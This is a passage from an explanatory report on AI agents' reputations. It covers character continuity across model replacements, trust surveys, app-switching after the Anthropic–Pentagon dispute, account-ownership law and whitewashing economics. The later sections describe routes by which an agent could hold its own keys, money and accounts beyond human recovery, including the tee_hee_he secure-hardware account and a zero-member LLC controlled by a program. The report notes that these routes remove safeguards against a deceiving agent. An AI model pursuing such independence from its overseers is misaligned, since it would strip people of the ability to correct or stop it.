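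Loi therefore distinguishes the continuity of a character from the continuity of its bearer, meaning the model, conversation or larger system that produces the character. Either can persist without the other, since another model can reproduce the character closely, and a single conversation can continue after the character has changed. Users might suffer a real loss when a familiar character disappears, even if no individual has ceased to exist. They might also lose nothing that matters to them if a new model takes over but the character remains.

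Loi stresses that the argument is conditional. People may be recognising a few stock phrases or reacting to a brand name. A proper test would hide the source, remove the familiar phrases and ask people to rate new texts on unfamiliar tasks. If their ratings still agreed, the case for a real character would be much stronger. Nobody has reported such a test, and Loi treats the GPT-4o campaign as an illustration rather than proof.

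There is also more than one reasonable way to identify the bearer. Loi cites Douglas and colleagues (2026), who distinguish six ways to draw the boundary of an AI "self". These six ways lead to different answers when applied to the replacement of GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

| Framing | What counts as the agent | Did it survive the change to GPT-5? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained numbers | No |
| Instance | One running conversation | Doubtful, even if the user continued an old chat |
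| Collective | All the copies running at the same time | No |
| Lineage | A succession of related models | Yes |
| Character | A recognisable way of responding | Only as far as GPT-5 responded in the same way |
| Scaffolded system | The model with its memory, tools and instructions | Largely, if the memory and instructions carried over |

OpenAI's announcement fits the lineage view, since it presents newer models as having taken on what users liked about GPT-4o. The user who wrote about Rui was closer to the weights view. People who saved a companion's style and stories were relying on the character or the scaffolded system. OpenAI and these users could agree on the technical facts and still disagree about whether the same agent remained.

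Douglas and colleagues also tested whether models can adopt these different boundaries and whether doing so affects their behaviour. Loi points out that a boundary is not correct just because a model adopts it. This is a good reason to discount the reply in which GPT-5 told a user it was a different being. With other instructions, it might have said it was the same companion, and neither reply would establish whether it was.

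### When behaviour, history or name matters most

The product's name and convenience are probably enough to keep people who use an AI mainly as a tool. Most ChatGPT users moved to newer models without going back to GPT-4o, and many praised GPT-5. They had little reason to care about the character if the work got done. They may be loyal to the company or brand, or simply not want to learn another product.

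Behaviour seems to matter most to people who treat the AI as a companion. Replika's users were distressed when their companions' behaviour changed, even though the name and the app stayed the same. Users in the experiment were also distressed when the companion turned cold and nothing else about it changed. Style was also one of the most common reasons for wanting GPT-4o back.

Shared history may strengthen an attachment but seems less able to sustain it alone. Ru cites a 2013 experiment by Aylett and colleagues in which an artificial agent moved from one body to another. Its memory of earlier interactions affected how competent people thought it was, but was not enough to convince them that it was the same agent. The task was short, and memories from years of companionship could matter much more. The successful moves to GPT-5 combined saved memories with a careful imitation of the old style,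 so they don't show whether memories alone would have been enough.

Ru proposes that people give most weight to whatever best identifies the agent in their own relationship with it. For one user this might be a voice, and for another a private joke. If so, two followers could see the same update and disagree about whether the agent had survived it. The proposal is plausible but untested.

Followers of a public persona have little private history with it, so its name and manner should matter more to them. The manner is also easier for an operator to keep, because thousands of public posts can serve as examples for a new model. Followers who want entertainment may lose nothing when the model changes. Those who rely on the persona for financial or medical advice could lose a great deal without noticing, because the advice may get worse while the manner stays the same.

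Researchers could separate these influences by randomly assigning an agent's regular followers to versions that keep or change its name, its manner, its memory of them and the accuracy of its advice. They would then record who came back after a month and who still acted on the advice. If people kept following less accurate advice because the manner was familiar, an operator could change the model and keep trust that the new model had not earned.

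## Do people trust the AI product, the brand or the company?

Someone who keeps using ChatGPT after OpenAI changes the model may trust the chatbot, the familiar name or the company behind it. People can trust one of these without trusting the others. They can rely on a product whose maker they dislike, or try a product they don't know, such as Gemini, because they already know the Google name. Which of these people trust determines whose conduct can improve or damage an AI agent's reputation.

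### What the Global Dialogues surveys asked

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which collects public opinion on AI, surveyed about 1,000 people per round in 2025. According to CIP's *Global Dialogues*, participants come from Prolific, a research recruitment website, and spend 15 to 60 minutes online answering questions and responding to one another's views. Journalists and CIP itself often quote three of the results as if they meant the same thing.

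| Question, in CIP's paraphrase | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do you trust your AI chatbot to act in your best interests? | May 2025 | 58% do (28% for elected officials) |
| The same question | March, May and August 2025, pooled | 50% do |
| Could AI make better decisions on your behalf than your government representatives? | The same three rounds, pooled | 38% agree |

The first result has changed the most in the retelling. Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58% of people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives. But Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% trusted their chatbot and 28% trusted elected officials, which suggests that people weren't asked to choose between the two. Those figures put the share who trusted their chatbot but not their representatives between 30%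 and 58%.

The pooled figures come from the Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP) *People are relying on AI for emotional support*. Other CIP summaries give 55% or 56.6% for trust in chatbots, perhaps because they cover different rounds or treat neutral answers differently.

The 38% were comparing AI's judgement with that of politicians, whom few participants trusted, and did not necessarily want AI to govern. In a 2026 round, the Collective Intelligence Project found that 36.6% still thought AI could decide better, but only 3.7% wanted an AI to make community decisions for them. About half wanted an AI to explain the issues while they decided for themselves.

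CIP also asked whether people trust AI companies to do what is right. Agnew, CIP's research director, reports that 34.6% trusted the companies and 36.9% distrusted them, while 56.6% trusted chatbots and 15.5% distrusted them. The different wording of the two questions may account for part of this gap, since a chatbot that helps with a job application is acting in the user's interests even if the user thinks its maker treated artists badly.

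The samples are far from representative of the world's population. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield, 2026) compared seven rounds with that population by country, sex and age. After weighting to correct the imbalances, a typical round of 1,075 people is only as precise as a random sample of 189. That widens the margin of error from about 3 points to 7, still much too small to explain a 22-point gap between chatbots and companies. Everyone in the sample was also online and had signed up to take surveys, which weighting cannot correct.

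### Why Morning Consult found so much distrust

*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), from the polling company Morning Consult, ranks AI as the tenth most distrusted of 198 brand categories in the United States. The share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Average net trust in ten leading AI brands (the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it) peaked at about 12 points in October 2025, then fell to 8.5.

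Americans trust AI brands less than other brands, but more of them trust the average AI brand than distrust it. Of those surveyed in March and April, 73% had no opinion on Anthropic and 44% had none on OpenAI.

Much of the remaining disagreement with CIP comes from where people live. Net trust in ChatGPT was 18 points in the United States and 3 in Canada, but 72.5 in India and 80.4 in Nigeria. It averaged 36.3 across 28 countries, fairly close to the 41 points that Agnew's figures imply for chatbots. CIP's participants were young, but that probably matters less. In Morning Consult's international averages, adults under 30 trusted ChatGPT only two points more than all adults did, and in the United States they trusted it less.

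The wording of the question also affects how much trust people report. Morning Consult asks whether people trust a brand "to do the right thing". When it instead asked Americans whether AI companies could be trusted to use AI responsibly, net trust was −14. The second question brings possible harm to mind and is about a whole industry, not a product the respondent may use every day.

Morning Consult used the same wording for products and their makers, so its data also allow a fairer comparison between the two. OpenAI's net trust among Americans was about 9 points, half of ChatGPT's. This gap is much smaller than the one CIP found, but in both cases people trusted the product more than the company. Some of the gap may reflect familiarity, since people with no opinion of OpenAI pull its score towards zero.

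Everyday experience may explain why people trust AI products more than the companies that make them. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) used language models to classify 230,576 Reddit posts about generative AI. Personal experience was the main reason people gave for both trust and distrust, but posts expressing distrust mentioned the companies more often. Users see for themselves how a chatbot helps them, but may hear about its developer mainly when something has gone wrong. The posts discussed competence far more than ethics. The models were poor at recognising ethical judgements, though, so the true difference may be smaller.

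### One name over many products

Economists call it umbrella branding when a company sells several products under one name. Customers who liked an earlier product expect the next one to be similar. They also have reason to think the company will be careful, because a bad product could reduce sales of all the others.

Suppose a company has n products, and customers' trust in each is worth v in future profit. The company could save money by skimping on one of them. If each product has its own name, the company risks only v. If they share a name, and a bad product destroys a fraction s of the trust in each of the others, it risks

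v + s × (n − 1) × v

If a company has five products with $10 million of profit at stake on each, and s is one half, the amount it risks rises from $10 million to $30 million. This makes its promise of quality more believable, but the company also loses $30 million if the failure is an honest mistake.

Laughlin's report gives examples of people extending their trust or distrust of a familiar brand to an AI product that shares its name. Google Search is the most trusted brand in Japan, and Laughlin thinks this has helped Gemini gain users and trust quickly there. Meta AI is the only AI brand that most Americans who don't use AI have an opinion about, probably because they already know Facebook and Meta. About 30% of Americans distrust Meta AI, more than distrust any other leading AI brand.

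A good reputation does not guarantee that each new version will be well received. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* compared Reddit discussions around model releases and found that Claude 4 had the most favourable reception, while Claude 4.1 was the only Anthropic release with a negative one. It identifies a new weekly usage limit, which Anthropic had announced about two weeks before the release of Claude 4.1, as one of the main themes. Users' anger at a company policy may therefore have affected how they received a model that had nothing to do with it.

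An operator can choose how closely to associate its agent with the model's developer. An agent that advertises the model it runs on benefits from the developer's reputation but is also exposed to the developer's scandals. Lobstar Wilde's followers followed it for its lobster persona, so a scandal at the company behind its model might not have affected them much.

### Why copies share a reputation

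A popular chatbot runs as a huge number of copies at once. Copies of the same version have the same weights, so one person's experience is evidence about what others can expect. Human colleagues are much less alike, so a good experience with one accountant is weaker evidence about another at the same firm.

Pooling these experiences can reveal faults that one person is unlikely to encounter in ten conversations. If a million people have ten conversations each, a fault that occurs once in a million conversations should appear about ten times. Newcomers can benefit from this record before they have used the product. But the record depends on users noticing and reporting failures, and it is less informative about an agent with different instructions, tools or memory.

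The same similarity means that copies of a model share its faults. If 1,000 human tax advisers have 100 clients each, and each adviser has a 1% chance of misreading a new rule, about ten will get it wrong. That affects about 1,000 clients, who can move to a better adviser. If the advisers are instead 1,000 copies of a model that has a 1% chance of misreading the rule, there is a 99% chance that no client is harmed and a 1% chance that all 100,000 are. The average harm is the same, but if the model does misread the rule, clients can't fix the problem by switching to another copy, and they all have reason to blame the same name.

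Rare faults are also more noticeable in a widely used product. A person who has ten conversations a day would encounter a one-in-a-million failure about once every 270 years. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 such failures daily, enough for newspapers to report on them regularly even if the product were safer than the alternatives.

A developer can correct every copy at once, whereas an accounting firm has to retrain its staff one by one. After the correction, old failures are poor evidence about the new version. The public may still associate those failures with the name, particularly if nobody outside the company can check the fix. A fault in every copy could destroy the reputation they share, but whether it does depends on how many people hear about it, care about it and have an alternative.

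### Users' response to the Pentagon dispute

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a good test of whether a company's conduct affects use of its product. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that Anthropic lost a contract on 27 February 2026 after refusing to let Claude be used for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, with limits it said were similar. Critics urged people to leave ChatGPT, and an Instagram account called "quitGPT" gained about 10,000 followers.

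*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates by the analytics company Sensor Tower of the effect on the two apps in the United States.

| US measure | Change |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls, 28 February | Up 295% in a day |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT, 28 February | Up 775% in a day |
| ChatGPT daily users, 1 March | Down 2% in a week |
| Claude downloads, 28 February | Up 51% in a day |
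| Claude daily users, 1 March | Up 8% in a day |

The 2% fall is a better guide to how many people stopped using ChatGPT than the 295% rise in deletions that attracted attention. If one in 1,000 users normally deletes the app each day, a 295% rise means that about four do and 996 keep it.

A small loss for ChatGPT could still be a large gain for Claude. Lee puts ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's, so Claude's audience would have grown by 60% if 1% of ChatGPT's users had also started using Claude. On 2 March, Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Anthropic said more than a million people signed up each day that week (Fortune, 2026).

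Product quality doesn't easily explain the sudden jump, since neither chatbot is likely to have changed much overnight. Publicity may have contributed as well as approval, because many people were probably hearing of Claude for the first time. Downloads of Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, also rose, by 9%. That fits the idea that some people wanted any alternative to ChatGPT, though the rise is small.

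The longer trend is harder to attribute to the dispute. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a brief from another analytics company, reports that Claude's share of daily US chatbot app users rose from 1.5% in January to 13.1% in April, while ChatGPT's fell from 45.3% to 38.1%. But rivals had been catching up with ChatGPT well before the dispute. Three weeks before the Pentagon deal, Fortune (2026) reported that Gemini's share had risen from 14.7% to 25.2% in the year to January.

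Paid subscriptions to Claude rose too. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* reports that they more than doubled in early 2026, based on card data from about 28 million US consumers. The steepest rise began in late January, a month before Anthropic lost the contract, and EMARKETER credits new products and viral marketing as well as the dispute. By June the number of paying consumers was about 75% higher than in January, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). That increase is smaller than EMARKETER's, possibly because the figures use different starting dates or because some people who subscribed in the spring later cancelled. The data exclude businesses and free users, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions* points out.

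Most people who started using Claude seem to have kept using ChatGPT. In the June edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), 65.8% of Claude's users also used ChatGPT in May, up from 58.3% in January. The July edition, *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), measured how much time people spent in their old app in the 30 days after downloading a new one. ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT. In the other three pairings Apptopia examined, people spent more time in the old app than before.

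Most likely, Anthropic's conduct persuaded many people to try Claude and Claude's quality persuaded them to keep using it. Claude's share of visits that chatbots send to other websites weakly supports this. It more than doubled in March, then slipped from 2.91% to 2.66% in April, according to TechRadar (2026), so most of the gain outlasted the first month of anger. Surveys showed much less change than the app stores did. In the year to April, Anthropic's net trust among Americans rose by 1.4 points and OpenAI's fell by 2.2.

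### Grok's growth during a scandal

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, gained users during a scandal. At the start of 2026, people used it to make sexualised images of women and children without consent, which brought condemnation and investigations in several countries. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) cites Apptopia data showing that Grok's share of the US market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January. Kantrowitz (2026), also citing Apptopia, gives 15.2% for January and notes that downloads surged just as the story broke.

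The scandal may have publicized Grok, and some of the new users presumably wanted the feature that caused the scandal. Others may have come for unrelated reasons, since Grok had been growing for a year. Although Grok gained users, xAI's net trust fell by 5.5 points in the year to April, the largest drop among the ten brands in Laughlin's comparison. Most Americans had no opinion of xAI, so many of those who came to distrust it may never have used Grok.

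Grok did lose users later. Apptopia's July brief reports that Grok's daily US users had fallen by 28.2% since April, mostly because casual users left. Competition is a simpler explanation than the scandal, because a growing share of Grok's remaining users were also using Claude and ChatGPT, but a delayed reaction to the scandal is possible.

### Trust, habit and convenience

Apart from trust, habit is probably the strongest reason people keep using a chatbot. Apptopia reported in its May brief that about 68% of the heaviest users of AI apps were still heavy users a month later, and almost none stopped altogether. Half of the lightest users stopped each month. Heavy users may trust AI more, but they have also built it into their routines.

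Default settings help too. Google has put Gemini into its search engine, Chrome and Android phones, so people can start using it without choosing it. This could explain some of Gemini's growth, though Gemini was also the only leading AI brand to gain much trust among Americans in Laughlin's report (6 points). But a powerful distributor doesn't guarantee success. Daily US users of Microsoft's consumer Copilot app fell by 60% in the first months of 2026.

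Switching costs are the time, money and information that people lose when they change products. A second chatbot takes a minute to install, but it will not have the information that the first has stored about the user. Anthropic released a tool for importing this information into Claude at about the time of the Pentagon dispute, which made switching easier just when more people wanted to. Some people who seemed to switch for moral reasons might not have done so without the tool.

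Estimates of how many people use more than one chatbot vary widely. Apptopia found that 86% of US users regularly used only one app, with regular use defined as opening it at least five times in a month. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, only 17.6% used a single platform. Its respondents were probably keener on chatbots than average, and some may have counted services they rarely open. If Apptopia's estimate is more accurate for the general public, most people don't regularly use a second chatbot that they could compare with their own, and they would have to break a habit to switch after a scandal.

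Keeping an app also takes less trust than letting it act alone. In the Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP) August 2025 round, about eight in ten participants preferred a system that asks permission before acting in high-stakes matters such as money, even if that made it slower. CIP's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* also reports that almost nobody had delegated financial tasks to AI. Yet many of these people said they trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests.

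## Who controls an AI agent's reputation in practice and in law?

Anyone who can publish under an AI agent's name can use the trust people have in it, whether they trust its persona, its brand or the company behind it. This is usually the operator, but it can also be an employee who has the password or someone who has stolen it.

### Who can stop or redirect an agent

An agent with a public following depends on several parties, and each can cut off something different.

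| Party | What it can take away or redirect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of passwords and keys | Can post as the agent, lock others out and move its money | The platform may restore the account, but cryptocurrency transfers are usually final |
| Operator | Can change the persona, memory or model, or stop the agent | The followers and old posts, while the account exists |
| Model's developer | Can withdraw a hosted model or refuse to serve the operator | The name, memory and account, which the operator can connect to another model |
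| Platform | Can suspend the account or show its posts to fewer people | The agent's files, its money elsewhere and any fans who look for it |
| Payment provider | Can refuse payments or freeze a balance | The audience, and any cryptocurrency in the operator's own wallet |
| Courts | Can order any of these people and companies to act | Anything abroad, or in the hands of people nobody can identify |

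For an agent whose main asset is its audience, the platform is probably the most dangerous of these, because followers are attached to the account. Emily Hart's Instagram following disappeared as soon as the platform banned the account. A developer has less control, especially over an agent like Truth Terminal. It runs on a version of Llama, whose weights are free to download, so Meta cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer.

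### Truth Terminal's custody

Truth Terminal's admirers sent gifts to the bot, but Andy Ayrey controlled the wallet. According to ChainCatcher, he said in October 2024 that he would transfer the wallet to a trust or similar legal entity and leave the holdings alone until a transparent system of governance was in place. He also said he would not trade his own GOAT tokens, because he knew too much about how the bot worked for that to be fair.

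Later that month a hacker took over Ayrey's X account and used it to promote a new token called Infinite Backrooms, named after his website of conversations between AI models. People trusted Ayrey as the source of news about Truth Terminal, and the hacker could briefly exploit that trust without the bot's weights, memory or wallet. Ayrey's promise not to profit from inside knowledge may have made the account more useful to the hacker. X could return the account to Ayrey but could not reverse people's purchases of the token.

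In November Ayrey moved the bot's funds to a "multisig" wallet, with signers in several countries, according to CoinGape's *GOAT Price At Risk?*. Such a wallet requires several people to approve a payment, so one stolen key is not enough to empty it. This protects the bot's money better than its reputation, because one person with the password can still post to an ordinary social media account.

The law also seems to have treated the bot's wealth as Ayrey's. IQ.wiki's entry on Truth Terminal, a weak source, reports that existing laws made the tokens his personal property. Vasileva gives this some support in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*, reporting that lawyers looked for a way to assign the assets to the bot without leaving Ayrey a huge tax bill based on their paper value. Such a bill can be ruinous, since a 30% tax on tokens quoted at $1 million would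 be three times what they were worth if the price then fell by 90%.

In January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation to hold Truth Terminal's wallets and intellectual property. CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* (2025) reports that he compared the foundation to a guardianship and called it a short-term solution. He had also recruited a council of "highly ethical humans" to act as the bot's agents and advocates. According to ChainCatcher, the eventual aim was for the bot to become autonomous.

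The comparison with guardianship is imperfect. A guardian looks after property that belongs to someone else, such as a child. Truth Terminal is not a legal person, so the foundation would own the assets, and the foundation's rules would limit what its managers could do with them. The bot's independence would therefore depend heavily on who can appoint and dismiss the council.

It is also unclear what a foundation would have to own to own the agent. Ayrey told Agnew he was unsure whether "the agent" was the model, the ideas it spread or the bot that posted. A foundation can hold wallets and copyrights, but it can't control how a joke spreads once thousands of people are repeating it.

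It is unclear whether the foundation still holds the wallets, or whether it ever became independent of Ayrey. The Grid, a directory of cryptocurrency projects, still listed Truth Terminal as active in July 2026, but the entry does not mention the foundation.

### Two disputes over human accounts

Courts have more experience with disputes between people over who owns an account. Noah Kravitz reviewed mobile phones for the website PhoneDog and tweeted as @PhoneDog_Noah. When he left, he changed the username to @noahkravitz and kept about 17,000 followers. *Employee/Ex-Employer Lawsuit Over Twitter Account Settles* (Balasubramani, 2012) notes that Kravitz was a contractor and that he said PhoneDog had approved the change. PhoneDog had no written policy on who owned the account, according to *PhoneDog v. Kravitz Settlement Points to Need for Agreements on Ownership* (Snyder, 2012).

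PhoneDog sued in July 2011, claiming that Kravitz had taken its property and trade secrets and interfered with its business. It asked for $340,000. Kinnard's *Settlement in suit over value of Twitter followers* explains this as $2.50 per follower per month for eight months, which matches the total. Fortune's *Who owns your Twitter followers, you or your employer?* (2012) gives 18 months, but that would come to $765,000.

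The claim amounted to $20 per follower, 2,000 times the one cent per follower that the donation appeal in the earlier example raised. The judge allowed the claims to proceed, but the parties settled on confidential terms in December 2012, before any court had tested that valuation or ruled on who owned the account. Kravitz kept the account, which by then had more than 23,000 followers.

Eagle v. Morgan went to trial. Linda Eagle had co-founded Edcomm, a company that trained bank staff, and had given colleagues her LinkedIn password so they could help run her account. Another company bought Edcomm in 2010 and dismissed her in June 2011. Staff then used the password to lock her out. They replaced most of her profile with that of Sandi Morgan, the interim chief executive, but kept the web address containing Eagle's name, so people looking for Eagle would find Morgan.

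Edcomm controlled the account for just over two weeks before LinkedIn intervened. Eagle had regained control by 14 July, though Courthouse News reports that she claimed to have received no messages until October.

In *Ex-Employer’s Hijacking of a LinkedIn Account Is a Publicity Rights Violation*, Balasubramani describes the March 2013 ruling in Eagle's case against Edcomm. The judge found that Eagle's name had commercial value and that Edcomm had used it without permission. He also found that Edcomm had invaded her privacy by misappropriating her identity, and had misappropriated her publicity. But Eagle won no money. She could not name one client or deal she had lost, and the co-founder who testified about her losses admitted to guessing. The judge also refused punitive damages, because Edcomm might have believed it was protecting its own property.

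Her claim for conversion, the wrongful taking of property, also failed, because Pennsylvania law applied it to intangible property only when a document such as a deed or share certificate normally represented the right. Her identity theft claim failed too. According to the law firm Ogletree, the judge called the lockout "perhaps unscrupulous" but not clearly unlawful in the sense the statute required.

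Edcomm countered that the account had always belonged to it. The judge disagreed because Edcomm had not required employees to use LinkedIn, paid for their accounts or dictated what they wrote. Edcomm also had not proved that Eagle built her contacts with its time and money. The judge further reasoned that LinkedIn's agreement was with the individual user. Eric Goldman, commenting in Balasubramani's article, doubts this because he reads the clause the judge quoted as making users responsible for misuse, not as making them owners.

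A more recent case suggests that ordinary property law applies to social media accounts. In JLM Couture v. Gutman, a wedding-dress company and its former designer, Hayley Paige Gutman, fought over several accounts, including an Instagram page with more than a million followers. In January 2024 a US federal appeals court told the lower court to decide first who owned the accounts when they were created, then whether that owner had transferred them.

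Under that approach, the person who opened an AI agent's account would have a strong claim to it, even if the agent wrote every post. Disputes are therefore likely to be between people, such as when an employee writes a persona at work but runs it from a personal account. A contract signed in advance would settle most of these disputes.

Eagle's successful claims would be harder for an AI agent's operator to repeat, because they protected a real person's name. An invented persona has no such right, so its operator would have to rely on trademark, copyright or contract. Proving a loss might be easier for an AI seller that, unlike Eagle, keeps a record of every sale and where the customer came from.

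### What platforms allow and whether an AI can own property

Even when it is clear which of two people owns an account, the platform's terms still limit what either can do with it. Instagram's terms forbid users to buy, sell or transfer an account or username. Under LinkedIn's user agreement, an account belongs to the user even if an employer claims it, but the user may not transfer it. X prohibits people from selling usernames, although in 2025 it opened its own marketplace for inactive ones, which come without the previous holder's followers.

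X has gone further in court, arguing that it owns the accounts on its platform and that users have only a licence they can't pass on. It argued this in 2024 to oppose the transfer of Infowars' accounts, when the satirical site The Onion tried to buy Infowars, the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones's media company, out of bankruptcy. If courts generally accepted that argument, an operator wouldn't own its agent's X account, even if the account was its largest asset. Operators can often avoid a transfer by putting the account in a company's name and selling the company, since the account holder stays the same.

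An AI agent is in a weaker position than any of these people. No jurisdiction appears to let an AI own property in its own name. Chambers' *Fintech 2025* (2025), a legal guide, concludes that AI lacks legal personhood and cannot own property or make agreements independently, unless the law treats it as an agent or extension of someone else. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting AI legal personhood.

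Controlling a company might give an agent much of what owning property would. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the law professor Shawn Bayern proposed that someone could form a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its last member. The program would then control the company and, through it, the property the company owns. Many US states dissolve a company that has had no members for a certain time, and a judge would probably not let the arrangement stand if it harmed someone. Keeping a human member is much safer legally, but that member could change the agreement.

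### The value of a name when its owner changes unseen

Economists have studied what happens when a name outlasts the people behind it. In *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990), David Kreps asked why an owner who will soon leave a business would still treat customers well. His answer was that the owner can sell the name. Suppose an honest owner earns H in the final year, a dishonest one earns C, and the name will sell for S if its record is clean and for nothing otherwise. Honesty pays if

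H + S > C

If the owner of a name can make $10 by being honest or $15 by cheating, the owner will be honest as long as the name will sell for more than $5. The next owner will pay that much because customers still trust the name, and will want to protect it for the same reason. This works even if customers don't know who the owner is, as long as they hear about cheating.

Steven Tadelis was less reassuring in *What's in a Name?* (1999). In his model, some owners are more competent than others, and customers can see a name's record but not whether the name has changed owners. He proved that names will be traded in this model, and that competent owners can never be the only buyers of good ones. If customers pay $90 in advance for work under a good name and $70 under a new one, an incompetent buyer collects the extra $20 just as a competent one would, until the failures start to show. Competent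 owners can preserve a good name for longer, which makes them willing to pay more for it, but they can also build one themselves, so they have less need to buy.

Replacing an agent's model without notice is much like Tadelis's hidden sale. The operator is the same, but a different model now does the work, and followers keep relying on the old model's record. Kreps's argument still gives the operator a reason to be careful, because followers who discover worse work may leave. That reason is weaker if they would be slow to find out.

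Suppose an operator can save $2,000 a month by switching an agent to a cheaper model, the agent's name is worth $20,000, and followers will abandon it once they notice the difference. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, an observer needed about 600 decisions from each model to have a good chance of detecting a doubled rate of rule-breaking. If followers already know the old model's record and check 50 of the new model's decisions a month, they need a year, by which time the operator has saved $24,000, more than the name was worth. If they check 200 a month, they need three months, and the operator saves only $6,000 and would do better to keep the old model.

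The same secrecy hurts an operator who pays for a better model, because followers will be slow to notice the improvement too. If followers know that operators can change models freely, they have reason to trust every name a little less, including those of operators who never change theirs. Operators could avoid this by publishing the date and version of each change, ideally with confirmation from the company that hosts the model.

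The two theories have opposite implications for platforms' bans on selling accounts. A ban addresses Tadelis's worry by making it harder for an incompetent buyer to acquire a good reputation. But it also lowers the resale price that gives Kreps's departing owner a reason to stay honest. For AI agents, a ban looks like a poor trade-off. Followers would lose some of the protection that resale gives them, and the hidden change they most need to know about would still be possible, because an operator can replace the model without selling the account.

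### Whether an agent could hold its own channels

To control its own public presence, an agent would first need a password or key that no person can read. In October 2024 Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, offered the bot Truth Terminal a wallet of its own after it posted that it had "no personal autonomy" without one. IQ.wiki reports that the bot replied by asking what species "Russell" was, possibly meaning Armstrong's dog, and that traders bid up a coin of that name.

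That same month, developers at the AI company Nous Research and the blockchain research group Flashbots went further with an agent called tee_hee_he. They ran it inside secure hardware, which shields a program's data from the machine's owner, and had the program set new passwords for its X account. For a limited period, the developers could not log in and post as the agent. This gave the agent real control over the account, but someone still had to keep the machine running, and X could have suspended the account at any time.

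An agent would also need income to pay for computing, weights that no developer can withdraw, and a company or foundation to sign contracts for it. These conditions are becoming easier to meet as open models improve and become cheaper to run. Meeting them also removes safeguards. For example, nobody had to approve Lobstar Wilde's accidental gift. If nobody can recover an agent's password and it starts deceiving its followers, the only ways to correct it are to shut down the machine or persuade the platform to act.

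An agent that held its own keys would depend on just one fewer party. If five parties each have an independent 5% chance per year of cutting an agent off, it has a 77% chance of getting through the year. With four parties, the chance rises only to 81%.

Moving away from large platforms could help more. An agent with a website and a mailing list can contact its followers after a ban, and some decentralised social networks let users move to another host and keep their followers. But the agent would still need a domain name, a hosting company and an email service that will deliver its messages. Most of its potential audience is also on the large platforms, so an agent that left them would be more secure but would reach fewer new people.

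## What stops an agent from cashing in its reputation and starting again?

An operator who controls an agent's name can abandon that name. The agent could take payment for a large job, keep the money without doing the work, and reappear the next day under a new name with no complaints against it. Economists call this whitewashing. Whether this is profitable depends mostly on how much business the old name would have brought in and how quickly a new name could replace that business.

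### When honesty is worth more than one betrayal

Take an illustrative agent that handles $1,000 of its customers' money in each period and keeps a 5% fee, or $50. Its operator has a discount factor of 0.92, which means that a dollar one period from now is worth 92 cents today. This may be because the operator is impatient or because the business might not last. If the agent stays honest forever, its income is worth

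50 + 50 × 0.92 + 50 × 0.92² + … = 50 / (1 − 0.92) = $625

Suppose the agent could steal half of the money it handles. One betrayal would bring in $500, which is less than the operator would gain by keeping the agent honest if nobody would deal with it again after a betrayal. But for a less patient operator, with a discount factor of 0.88, honesty is worth only $417, so betrayal pays more. If the operator could later sell the agent's name, the resale price would be another reason to keep it honest.

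This calculation assumes that a cheat can never return. On the internet that is often false.

### Why newcomers have to pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies what happens when anyone can get a new name for free. In its model, strangers meet in random pairs each round and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Both get 1 point if they cooperate and nothing if they both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. Everyone can see every name's full record. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

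If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round, and almost nobody cheats. But when players can change names freely, a cheat can take the 2 points, drop the name and return as a newcomer whom everyone treats well. The group therefore has to treat newcomers badly. Under what Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate with established players, who cheat them part of the time. Established players then have a reason to behave, because if they changed names they would be treated as newcomers again.

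Honest newcomers have to pay too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. The average score per round falls from 1 to

1 − α / (2 − α)

If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average payoff is about 0.95, and established players have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. If a quarter leave, the average payoff is 0.86. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes. For example, distrusting newcomers only after somebody has misbehaved gains little, because somebody in a large population nearly always has.

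In real markets, dues usually take the form of worse terms for newcomers. Buyers were willing to pay Swanson's new eBay accounts 8% less, which may be an example. Dues could be unusually high in a market for AI agents, because operators can create thousands of agents and newcomers burden the group more when turnover is high.

If newcomers paid an entry fee, people could trust them at once instead of waiting for them to build a reputation. But Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out honest people with little money. A fee that a student running one agent could not afford might be trivial for a large company.

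AI buyers may not treat newcomers any worse than agents with a good record. *CoopEval* (2026) tested language models in games that reward selfishness, and found that the models cooperated more with agents that had no history yet than with agents that had cooperated in the last round. If AI buyers treated newcomers this well in a real market, a cheat would lose nothing by changing names.

### A model in which reputation is also something to steal

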